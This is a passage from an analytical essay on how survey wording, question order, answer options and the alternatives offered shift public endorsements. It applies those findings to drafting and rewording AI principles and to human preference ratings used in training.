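Forced choices avoid this problem because people have to pick one of two opposed positions, but the second position can introduce a new issue. For example, "Should the AI answer medical questions, or should it send people to a doctor?" makes people weigh an alternative they might not have thought of if asked only "Should the AI answer medical questions?" Kalton and Schuman report that adding a substantive alternative has often, though not always, made a large difference.

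Merely mentioning that one may disagree usually matters much less. Most early tests of such token balance found only small differences. One early experiment found a larger one when it asked about a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a serious fuel shortage. Adding "or do you oppose such a law?" reduced support from 38.3% to 29.4%, according to Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Quality of Data*. Shaeffer and colleagues also compared two ways of asking whether the US government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights during the war on terrorism. One used a brief form of balance ("is or is not doing enough"), and the other spelled out both sides. In one national survey, 67.4% and 66.5% answered that it was doing enough, and in the other 64.2% and 63.6%.

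Later evidence extends this to questions with no balance at all. Liu and Cho (2016), in *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, tested four versions of 16 questions and found a significant difference on only one question. When both options were spelled out, 83% of respondents said they followed the news regularly, compared with 87% or 88% under the other versions. One result in 16 tests could easily be chance. Liu and Cho had expected to find little, because a web page displays both answers however the question is phrased, whereas a telephone interviewer's one-sided question may leave respondents thinking less about the other side. Their respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. The older evidence is also mixed, as a pooled analysis of Schuman and Presser's experiments did find an effect of balance. Still, adding "or not" to an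 on-screen question about an AI principle is one of the safer edits a researcher can make.

### Room to have no opinion

Schuman and Presser also had interviewers ask about two proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway. When the interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less. Other researchers got similar results with an issue they had made up.

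A more forceful method is to begin with "Do you have an opinion on…?" and ask the main question only of those who say yes. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, Schuman and Presser found that this typically raised the share of people without an opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. Surprisingly, in most of the experiments the balance of opinion among people who gave one hardly changed, although the links between their answers to different questions sometimes changed.

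Offering a "don't know" option often reduces the number of endorsements without changing which side is ahead. Polis offers this option as a "pass" button. But passes lower the group-aware consensus, so a statement on an unfamiliar subject can miss the cut-off even if nearly everyone with a view supports it. Without the button, votes from people who had no view might have helped make the same statement a rule. The risk is greatest for principles about things few people have come across, such as how an AI agent should treat an instruction from another agent.

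### The question before

Graham Kalton and two colleagues asked some respondents about general driving standards first and then about those of younger drivers, and reversed the order for others. When the general question came first, 34% said general standards had fallen, compared with 27% when it came second. The whole effect came from respondents aged 45 or over, among whom the gap was 12 points. Answers about younger drivers were the same in either order.

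The best guess is that some people who have just complained about young drivers take the general question to be about everyone else. A general and a specific question on abortion produced the same effect, which seemed to disappear in a first test when other questions came between them. Many other experiments have found no effect of order, even among closely related questions.

The statement that comes before a general principle can change which exceptions people assume it has. A participant who has just voted for "The AI should never help anyone build a weapon" may take the next statement, "The AI should do what the user asks", to exclude weapons. If only the second statement becomes a principle, it won't include that exclusion. Varying the order from person to person prevents the sequence from favouring one statement across the whole sample, but it doesn't restore the meaning that a particular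 voter had in mind.

### Four accounts of why answers move

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) bring together the main explanations from six decades of behavioural research and apply them to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. Each explanation predicts a different effect on an endorsement when the wording changes.

The bleakest explanation comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several issues people's answers at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. If an endorsement is a non-attitude, it will be about as unreliable when people are asked about the same text again as when they are asked about a new one, and careful drafting can't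 preserve it. But non-attitudes can't be the whole explanation. Random answers would cancel out across a large sample, while answers to questions about "welfare" and questions about "the poor" have differed in the same direction since the 1960s. People without a view could produce that gap only by taking a cue from the tone of the words.

John Zaller, another political scientist, held that most people have many considerations about a political topic, some of them conflicting, and answer a question using a few, mainly those uppermost in their minds at the time. Smith's findings fit this well, because the same person can think of hungry children after hearing "the poor" and of government waste after hearing "welfare". If Zaller is right, people should still endorse a principle after extensive rewording if the new wording brings the same considerations to mind, but they may not if a single loaded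 noun is replaced. Endorsement is also a matter of degree. Someone who would agree three times out of four has a weak preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is still worth using.

The psychologist Paul Slovic went further and argued that people often construct a preference while they answer, partly from the task itself. People will choose option A over option B and then rate B higher on a numerical scale. They also choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate. Such *constructed preferences* imply that changing the task can matter as much as changing the words. The 2023 experiment changed the task from voting on statements to choosing between responses. Even if the rewriting had been perfect, people choosing between the same responses as the grader might not have chosen what their votes implied.

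Under the fourth explanation, people have stable views but *read the same words differently*. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Even plain words can be misread. When researchers in Britain tested questions on television viewing, almost everyone misunderstood the one about advertisements on "a weekday evening", often because they took a weekday to be any day of the week. People who consistently misread a principle in their own way will keep giving the same answer, so repeating the question will not expose the problem. When an editor then clarifies the text, as OpenAI does, people who had read it differently from the editor find that they have endorsed something else.

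These explanations can all be true of different people answering the same question. None of them fully explains the difference between "forbid" and "allow" questions, where people seem to hold the same attitude under either wording and the wording affects only how they turn it into a yes or no. This is the most benign case for a drafter, because the wording changes how many people endorse a principle but not what they think of it.

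### What makes wording matter less

Some evidence suggests that firm opinions resist changes of wording. Holleman's meta-analysis suggests that attitude strength partly explains why the forbid/allow gap varies so much. In early British experiments that Liu and Cho review, balanced wording affected older people less than younger ones on questions about health, perhaps because older people had already made up their minds. Familiarity with an issue also seems to reduce wording effects. CBS News asked whether the war in Iraq had been worth the costs, mentioning "removing Saddam Hussein from power" to half of the sample and only "the result of the war" to the other half. The first version drew more support early in the war, but the difference was small or absent in later polls, by which time Americans had had years to form a view.

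Relying on this for any particular question would be rash. Changes of wording affected older people less on health, but in the driving experiment question order affected only people aged 45 or over. Most people have also had much less time to think about how a chatbot should behave than about war or welfare.

Hearing opposing arguments can also reduce framing effects. In a 1997 experiment described in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026), people read an article that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public safety. Those who read the free-speech version were more willing to allow the rally. Outside the laboratory, though, people usually hear both arguments. In experiments published in 2004 by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, people given two opposing frames at once tended to fall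 back on their own values. In 2003, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson reported that discussion eliminated a framing effect when the group included people who had read different articles, but not when everyone had read the same one.

This favours proposals such as Frazier's council, with its three months of preparation, over a ten-minute survey. The benefit depends on who takes part and what they have read. If all the members learn about AI from one company's briefing, their views might still reflect that briefing after three months of discussion.

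Wording can matter even when people see both sides. In three experiments with 655 participants, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* tested how people respond to arguments for and against something, such as euthanasia or barbecues in public parks. Those considering whether to forbid it moved further from their original position than those considering whether to allow it, apparently because the word "forbid" led them to treat opposing arguments more fairly. An assembly debating whether to forbid something may therefore reach a different conclusion from one debating whether to allow it, even if both hear the same arguments.

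Closer attention is less certain to reduce framing effects. People who skim an article can't respond to its framing, so including them may make the effect look smaller than it is among careful readers. Excluding them improves the data but could increase the measured effect.

### What a split ballot can't settle

Fowler (2004), in *More on the Value of Split Ballots*, gives several reasons to doubt that experts can spot the dangerous edits by reading them. Most of the experiments had fewer than 80 people per version. In one, 71% of respondents said they had at some time had at least 12 alcoholic drinks in a year, but only 53% of those asked another version said they had averaged more than one drink a month in any year, which is almost the same quantity. Some of the second group probably thought they had to have drunk in every month. Adding examples to a question about strenuous household tasks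 raised the average from 2.7 to 4.7 days a month, but adding them to a question about dental visits changed nothing. The effect of swapping an adjective for its opposite is no easier to predict. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh tested thirteen pairs in twelve studies, and the effect of positive or negative wording was consistent for some pairs, such as simple and complicated, but not for others, such as clear and unclear.

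One of Fowler's results is directly relevant to merged principles. When a single question covered three conditions (an injury, in a car, because of the respondent's own driving), 8% said yes, but when interviewers asked about the conditions one at a time, only 2% met all three. Fowler thinks people had not attended to every part of the long question. Similarly, a participant who approves a principle asking for "the most thoughtful, truthful and honest" answer may have considered only one of the adjectives.

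Split-ballot experiments are worth running, but even a larger sample won't let them identify the right wording. Researchers can check answers about how many times people saw a doctor against medical records, but there is no record of what somebody really thinks about speeches against democracy. A split ballot on opinions therefore tests only whether two versions agree with each other. Sometimes one version is plainly defective, and interviews about how people understood it can show why, but often neither is. Smith warned that a politician who saw only the welfare question might cut public assistance with a clear conscience, and that one who saw only the question about the poor could make the opposite mistake. Kalton and Schuman advise asking about anything important in several forms and contexts. This guards against being misled by one odd question, though Schuman and Presser had found in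 1977 that combining items into an index does not adequately solve the wording problem.

A split ballot cannot identify the people whose answers would change with the wording, because each respondent sees only one version. Researchers could show both versions to the same people, but the first question would then become part of the context for the second. Some people will repeat their first answer to be consistent, and others will assume that the researcher wants a different one.

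## How far wording moves answers about AI

Experiments so far give only patchy support to the idea that small changes of wording move answers about AI further than answers about welfare or free speech. One might expect larger effects for AI because few people had thought about rules for it before 2023. But adding or removing arguments barely changed support for a pause on AI development, and describing models in human terms barely changed readers' views of them. Answers shifted much more when pollsters kept a proposal the same and changed the alternatives people could choose.

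### A pause on AI development, asked three ways

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 American adults, quoted its fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of those surveyed, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

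The original question mentioned only people who favoured a pause, so YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens. Support for a pause was 57% when the question left out the letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when it also cited critics who thought the letter overstated the risks. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among these versions.

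With about 333 people per version, though, a true difference of seven points would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The result rules out a gap nearly as large as the one between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", but not a smaller gap that could still push a statement below a cut-off like the one in the 2023 constitution experiment.

Agreement with the original wording also fell eight points between the two polls, twice the largest gap between the versions. The drop could have come from the letter being older news by the second poll, from people answering the question after a series about human extinction instead of before one, or from the slight change in who was eligible. A developer can therefore get a different level of agreement even when repeating a question word for word, so when the wording has been edited, the edit may not explain the whole difference.

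On another question, 46% of people in both polls were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, even though the second poll dropped an earlier question about superhuman intelligence and first let people say that such an end was impossible. Naming a particular danger made more difference. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were concerned, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race has reason to worry about its end in general. Similarly, a vote on "The AI should avoid causing harm" might understate how much people care about the particular harms it covers.

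Comparisons between pollsters are much harder to interpret. Later that April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, found 51% support for a pause among American adults. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders and gave the opposing view of others. Rethink Priorities thinks this more neutral framing may explain the lower figure, but the respondents also came from a different panel, and about 20% took a neutral position.

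The same survey shows how far polls can differ for reasons other than wording. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and got 70%. The gap was wider on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 9% of Monmouth's respondents saying it would and 48% of Rethink's. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm. Either difference might have mattered a great deal. But since the pollsters differed by 15 points on nearly the same question, these results can't show how much of the 39-point gap comes from the wording.

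### Human-like descriptions and labels

Critics of AI journalism often object to language that attributes thoughts or intentions to models because they expect it to make readers overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Americans recruited online answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles, and then answered again. The articles were about either large language models or recommendation systems, and each set came in two versions, one more anthropomorphic than the other. Participants given the more anthropomorphic version read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

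The 718 people who read these texts gave their views on questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so their result is some evidence that the effect is absent or small, not just a failure to find one. They add that a small effect could still build up over years of reading.

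A further 97 people read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance matters more than style, which seems likely, but this part of the experiment had no control group. They compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones, and the questions about safety testing were different the second time. Even with these articles, the evidence on whether readers' fear of losing control changed was inconclusive.

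These results suggest that a developer who briefs people before a vote has more reason to worry about which risks and benefits the briefing covers than about whether it says a model "thinks". Everyone in the experiment answered the same questions and only the background reading varied, so the results don't show that human-like language is harmless in the principle itself.

The name of a technology can matter more than the style of the prose around it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for an automated system. The terms accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed. But when people compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference.

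In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker. Depending on the version, a manager, an algorithm, an artificial intelligence or some other system either gave the worker a maintenance job in a factory or judged the worker's performance in a call centre. People thought the decisions were fairer, and trusted the system more, when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" rather than "artificial intelligence". But the labels didn't affect the average of seven questions about whether the procedure was just. Langer and colleagues think the effects on separate questions may have cancelled out.

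No label was the safest choice for every task. A system called a "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of any for judging employees and the least favourable for assigning their work. Participants in the 2023 experiment voted on what "the AI" should do, and some might have voted differently if the wording had been "the computer program". Asking several questions about a principle, or asking how a person in the model's position ought to act, might make answers less sensitive to the label, though Langer and colleagues didn't test principles.

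### What people can choose instead

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely American voters. The institute calls its research independent, but it is also an advocacy body. Its *New Polling* (2026), which announced an earlier poll, includes the message that voters "want lawmakers to act". The results in its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) show how much support for a proposal depends on the alternative it is compared with.

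| Proposal | Alternative offered | Chose the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a local data centre | A data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Ban a local data centre | A data centre whose AI systems must follow safety and other rules | 38% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation of AI systems | 63% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety and security measures | 21% |

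Support for the data-centre ban fell by 19 points between the two questions, although the ban was worded identically in both. Support for the ban on more powerful AI, whose wording was almost the same in both, fell by 42 points. For comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points over four months, which is a rapid change.

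On its website, the AI Policy Institute presents the data-centre result as "The same ban, two framings". But the options changed between the two questions, so this isn't a framing effect in the usual sense. Someone who prefers a regulated data centre to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated data centre, would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other without being inconsistent. Reporting only that 57% want a ban would be accurate but could mislead, because it would leave out the condition that made the ban attractive.

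The AI Policy Institute also reports that support for federal oversight held up across eight framings, ranging from 59% to 78%. Most of these framings describe different policies, however. The full questions in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) show that 59% supported letting government experts test models for national-security risks, while 78% preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation. Two of the questions come closer to rewording the same policy. Support for a government safety review was 69% when the alternative was helping companies develop AI quickly and 68% when it was light-touch oversight.

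Even that similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone apparently answered all eight oversight questions, and earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The institute says it used split samples for some topics, and the toplines give subsample sizes for questions that only some people answered, but they give none for the oversight questions.

The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, made players choose which of two groups a car should kill. Their choices seemed to show, for example, that people would rather save the young than the old. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray challenged this interpretation by also letting people choose to treat both groups equally, and many did. The forced choice had recorded a preference between lives even for people who wanted the car to ignore the differences between the groups.

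Leaving out the alternatives can produce very high agreement. In the institute's June poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That proposal is similar to the temporary ban that only 21% chose over mandatory safeguards. The two proposals cover different systems, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But people judged the 82% proposal on its own, so they could agree without giving up an alternative, and a tendency to agree with any statement may also have raised the figure. Participants in the 2023 experiment also voted on single statements without alternatives.

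### Ratings of similar requests in different words

The ratings that developers use to train models can sometimes show whose answers change with the wording, which a split ballot can't, because one person may rate two versions of much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Software that measures similarity of meaning picked out seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged three of them equivalent.

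In 281 cases, a person rated both versions in an equivalent pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other version.

| Subject of the pair | Average harm rating, first version | Average harm rating, second version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
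|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The average ratings for the prompts about an app differ by about one point, so a split-ballot experiment would probably have found no wording effect. Yet more than a fifth of raters changed their rating by over 30 points.

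It is less certain that the wording caused that change, because the pairs are not all equivalent. One prompt about Goldman Sachs is about which degrees its senior executives commonly hold, and the other is about where its chief executive went to college. The researcher matched them because both are harmless. One of the app prompts is about finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other includes a request for "detailed steps" without that assurance, so a careful rater could reasonably consider it more harmful. The reactor prompts are closer in meaning, but one is about ignoring alarms and the other about maximising power. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the small number of pairs and the need for independent judges.

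People also rate the same text differently on different occasions. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Some of the large differences in PluriHarms would presumably have appeared even without rewording, but nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary inconsistency.

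A follow-up survey with 15 participants and two pairs of prompts from PluriHarms does little to settle the matter. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points between versions, but the effect was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart. It is hard to see how the averages could shift so far if so few people's ratings moved that much.

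Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here "inconsistent" has a special meaning. For each rater *a* and each theme *t*, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency(a, t) = variance of *a*'s ratings within theme *t* ÷ variance expected in a random set of *a*'s ratings of the same size.

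A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. It does not compare two wordings of the same request. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons a 90 counts as consistent. Scoring a question about the history of weapons low and a request for instructions to build one high makes a rater look less consistent, although many people would call that good judgment.

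The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority view. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine these, as 28 of about 150 prompts. If so, dropping the less consistent half of raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Dropping a random half for comparison would show how many verdicts flip regardless of raters' consistency.

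Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies would not average out over many ratings, because the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower and this bias would remain. But this argument relies on the same ratio, and people who distinguish between mild and severe prompts on a theme may have good reasons for giving lower ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who passed attention checks.

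Ghafouri and colleagues object to handling the problem with better statistical models of noise, because such models would treat an absent opinion and one that depends on context as different amounts of the same error. They argue that a developer should discard the absent opinion but might still learn from the other. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would add about $250, but concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters by consistency leads to better-trained models. The weaknesses of their figures don't undermine their case for checking consistency, because without repeated items a developer can't tell a considered rating from one that the same person would reverse next week.

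### Changing the question or the task

Instructions to raters are also a kind of wording. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game and asked which they preferred. The game awards points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and deducts a point for each move. The car in one clip might gain more points during the clip, while the car in the other makes better decisions about how to reach the goal. A person who knows the scoring could sensibly prefer either clip, depending on whether they are judging the points gained so far or the decisions.

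In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question. This moved preferences towards the intended way of judging, but the effect was statistically significant only for some ways of judging in some settings. Showing people the relevant calculations, or training them to judge in a particular way, worked more reliably. The game's goals stayed the same throughout, so people could give a different answer without wanting a different outcome. Similarly, raters may attend to tone when asked "Which reply is more respectful?" but to whether the reply helps when asked "Which reply would you want?"

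A bigger change is to ask people to make choices instead of describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, correctly predicted 74% of these from a person's earlier choices and 71% from their written instructions. The difference is statistically significant but is less than half a choice out of 13.

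The problem seems to be how people write rules, rather than written rules as such. Instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task predicted new choices about as well as the earlier choices did. About half of the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions and a quarter equally well through both. When Ellis and Huang let participants pick a method, the participants did no better than chance at picking the one that worked best for them.

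The lottery experiment was a fairly easy test of how well past choices predict new ones, because the new problems closely resembled the old ones. Choices between chatbot replies are less likely to predict what someone would want from an agent that manages their money. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating either a person's written principle or their rankings as the true preference and the other as a distortion. When the two conflict, a useful next step is to show the person the conflict.

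### Which changes mattered most

On this evidence, the alternatives offered affect answers most, though much of that effect is people responding sensibly to different options. Labels can affect trust and perceived fairness, but the effects vary with the task and the measure. Tone and one-sided arguments had the least effect on averages, though the app prompts show that individual answers can change while the average stays steady. Response format is the hardest to rank because it might explain much or little of the 39-point gap between two polls, and the controlled experiments used driving games and lotteries.

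This ranking is awkward for developers who try to preserve an endorsement by changing as few words as possible. Huang and colleagues kept much of the public's vocabulary in their training principles, but they turned a vote on a single statement into a comparison of two responses. OpenAI's participants did compare replies, but a reply ranked first of four might have ranked second if a better one had been included. In both cases, a record of the words alone would omit which alternatives, if any, people were given, and that is what is most likely to change the answer.

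## When an endorsement still covers a reworded principle

Suppose a panel of the public agrees that "The AI should not give medical advice", and the developer later wants to change the sentence. The 2023 experiment involved several similar statements, and someone could easily accept one and reject another. One starting statement was that the AI "should not act as if it is giving official professional advice", with medical and legal advice as examples. Anthropic's own constitution at the time had a principle against medical advice, with an exception for general questions about biology and medicine. Participants also voted on "AI should not give advice", which Huang and colleagues list among the statements with too little support.

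A developer who doesn't go back to the panel has to predict whether its members would accept the new text. The prediction is fairly safe if six things stay the same: the behaviour the text requires, its force, its scope, the alternatives people are considering, how people understand it and how the model interprets it. If any of these changes, the endorsement may still hold, but the developer needs to ask people or have a good reason not to.

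### Six things that should stay the same

The original statement and the reworded principle should require the same behaviour in the same cases. Two teams have reworded what was apparently one public statement, that the AI should have good qualities. Huang and colleagues' version favours the response with "the most good qualities". *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword the statement, and the result favours the response that "demonstrates good qualities of the assistant". A reply that boasts of the assistant's patience and learning would do better under the second version.

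*Force* is whether a principle is a ban, a duty, a preference or a permission. One public statement in 2023 was that the AI should "have an option to ask for additional clarification" when unsure. The researchers merged it with a statement that the AI should always ask questions, and the resulting principle favours the response that asks. When they told the trained model that the weather was "really squirbly today", it replied that it didn't know the word and asked them to rephrase. People who had voted only for the option to ask might have preferred that the model guess.

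A text's *scope* is the people, places and times it applies to. "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately" seems to be about the start of a conversation, but the training principle favours the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI", and the grader can apply it to any response. Users who already know they are talking to an AI may not want to be told repeatedly.

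The *alternatives* matter because, as the polls on banning more powerful AI showed, people who prefer a ban to no regulation may prefer safeguards to a ban. A panel member who votes for a rule against AI medical advice probably imagines the user seeing a doctor instead. If the developer then offers the model in places where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, the rule could lose that person's support even if its wording stays the same.

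People should also *understand* both texts the same way. Anthropic's 2023 constitution favoured responses suggesting that the assistant is "cautious and happy to be conservative". The drafters presumably meant "careful", but some American voters would read "conservative" politically. Replacing it with "careful" would preserve the drafters' meaning but not the meaning those voters judged. A developer therefore needs to know how people understood both the old text and the new one.

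Finally, the grader model should apply the text as people understand it. If it counts "drink plenty of water" as medical advice and the panel does not, training will discourage ordinary remarks that nobody meant to ban.

### Logical equivalence

"The AI should not give medical advice" is logically equivalent to "The AI should withhold medical advice from everybody". A panel member may still accept the first and reject the second, because "withhold" and "everybody" make them think of a parent with a feverish child at three in the morning. This person need not be confused, since people don't see everything that follows from what they accept. A student, for example, can believe the axioms of geometry and doubt one of the theorems. Two equivalent sentences require the same behaviour when read literally, but they can differ in the alternatives they suggest and in how people or models understand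 them.

A reworded principle doesn't always have to be equivalent to the original for the endorsement to cover it. For example, the clarification "The AI may explain medical facts, but it should not diagnose users or recommend treatments to them" explicitly permits something that the original may or may not have banned. A panel member who was worried about wrong diagnoses, and never meant to stop a chatbot from explaining what insulin does, would probably prefer the clarification. Keeping the original wording could serve this person worse, since a grader might apply the ban to medical facts too.

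But another member may have cast the same vote because they wanted no medical talk at all. The clarification suits the first member but overrules this one, and the voting record doesn't show how many members held each view.

### The same thing under another name, or a different thing

It can be hard to tell whether a new wording redescribes a subject or replaces it. Smith wrote that swapping "poor" for "welfare" can transform the answers "without obviously changing the meaning or intent of the question", but also thought that the two terms tap slightly different dimensions. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) calls welfare "simply another label for public assistance to the poor". Huber and Paris call the assumption that both terms refer to the same programmes "programmatic equivalence" in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence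 Assumption In Question Wording Experiments*. If that assumption is false, some of the gap between answers to the two questions comes from people judging different programmes rather than from framing.

In the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*, Matt Di Carlo thinks most people know that "assistance to the poor" describes welfare. But he allows that some may believe, correctly, that welfare is only one form of such assistance, and may support others, such as food stamps and public housing. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the programme most Americans associate with "welfare", is a tiny part of the country's welfare state.

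Some evidence suggests that people's answers depend on which programme they have in mind. *I Don't Agree with Giving Cash* reports a survey experiment in which aid in kind was more popular than cash, and food stamps and child-care subsidies were more popular than help with housing. Someone who thinks of cash on hearing "welfare" and of food stamps on hearing "the poor" can therefore answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. YouGov kept the subject fixed by applying "welfare" and "assistance" to the same programme, but it asked about government assistance, not "assistance to the poor", so its experiment can't show what people think of when they hear "the poor". Some respondents probably thought of a different programme when the wording changed, while others judged the same programme differently.

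If the rewording changes the principle's subject, the old endorsement is still sound but doesn't cover the new text, so the developer needs a new vote. If it changes only the framing, people have given two verdicts on the same principle, and the first was weaker evidence than it seemed, even for the original text.

A developer can investigate whether two wordings mean the same thing to people by asking for examples of what they had in mind. If "medical advice" makes the panel think of drug doses and "health guidance" makes it think of sleep and exercise, the two phrases cover different subjects. If panel members read the same ten replies and judge them differently depending on which label appears at the top, the label is framing their judgments.

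### Four views of what people endorse

The strictest view is that people endorse only the exact text, because nothing else is on record and any step beyond it gives power to whoever interprets it. Fowler's experiments are also a reason to distrust experts who call an edit harmless. Critics can answer that this view makes endorsements useless, since correcting a typing error would cancel them and a grader that compares responses can't use most of the sentences people like to vote on. Defenders can reasonably reply to the grader problem that the developer can write the final text first and ask people about that. The typing error problem is harder to answer, because defenders who admit that a corrected sentence is still the same sentence have accepted that meaning is what counts, which is most of what the critics wanted.

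Another view is that people endorse the behaviour a text leads to. Users see a model's replies but rarely read its constitution, so two texts that produce the same replies are equivalent to them. On this view, the edited CoVal rubrics are good evidence that an endorsement carries over, because they predicted people's preferences about as well as the full ones did. But nobody can check every case, and two texts that produce the same replies to a thousand prompts may produce different ones once the model gains a new ability. Testers can reduce this risk by searching for prompts where the replies are most likely to differ. People may also care about a developer's stated reasons, which this testing doesn't address. Someone content with a chatbot that declines to diagnose could still reject the rule behind it if the stated reason is that users can't be trusted with medical facts.

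Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, defend a third view, that the public should endorse aims and experts should write the rules. They imagine Alice, who is judging a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may choose a reply that makes survival less likely. Her approval of an action mixes what she wants with what she predicts. In simplified notation,

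approval(h, a) ≈ ∑ want(h, j) × expect(h, j, a), summed over all objectives j,

where want(h, j) is how far person h wants objective j, and expect(h, j, a) is how much h thinks action a would raise the chance of achieving it. Konya and colleagues take the first factor from the public and replace the second with the experts' estimate.

They tried this on chatbot conversations about mental health. About 300 members of the American public proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the proposals that had broad support, seven mental health experts refined them, and about 300 people voted on the refined text. Between 96% and 98% supported each set of objectives as a whole, and support was at least 92% in every demographic group. The participants were unusually optimistic about AI, which may have raised support. The experts then developed rules, partly from GPT-4's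 drafts, but the public did not vote on these. For example, the objective that the user avoids impulsive actions led to a rule against giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to break up with their partner.

To check the link between rules and objectives, experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. The score is the share who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, so it runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.35. This is better than it looks, because a rule can serve one objective well and be irrelevant to the others, but an average can also hide an objective that the rule harms. When a model used the rules to score 65 chatbot responses, its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' judgments of how well the responses served the objectives. The rules therefore did roughly what experts wanted, but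 these results don't show whether the public would have accepted them.

Experts might settle questions of value while appearing to settle questions of fact. An earlier project that asked the public about a mental health policy, rather than objectives, got 76% support, 20 points less than Konya and colleagues got. They suspect that their method did better because it removed disagreements about what would work. But some of the gap may have been disagreement about values, which will return as soon as someone writes a rule. For example, how much risk an anxious user may choose to run is not a medical question. Konya and colleagues can reply that the public's objectives include values, such as compassion, that limit how experts may pursue the outcomes. This is a real safeguard against the conflicts that participants foresee, but a weaker one against those that emerge only when an expert starts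 drafting.

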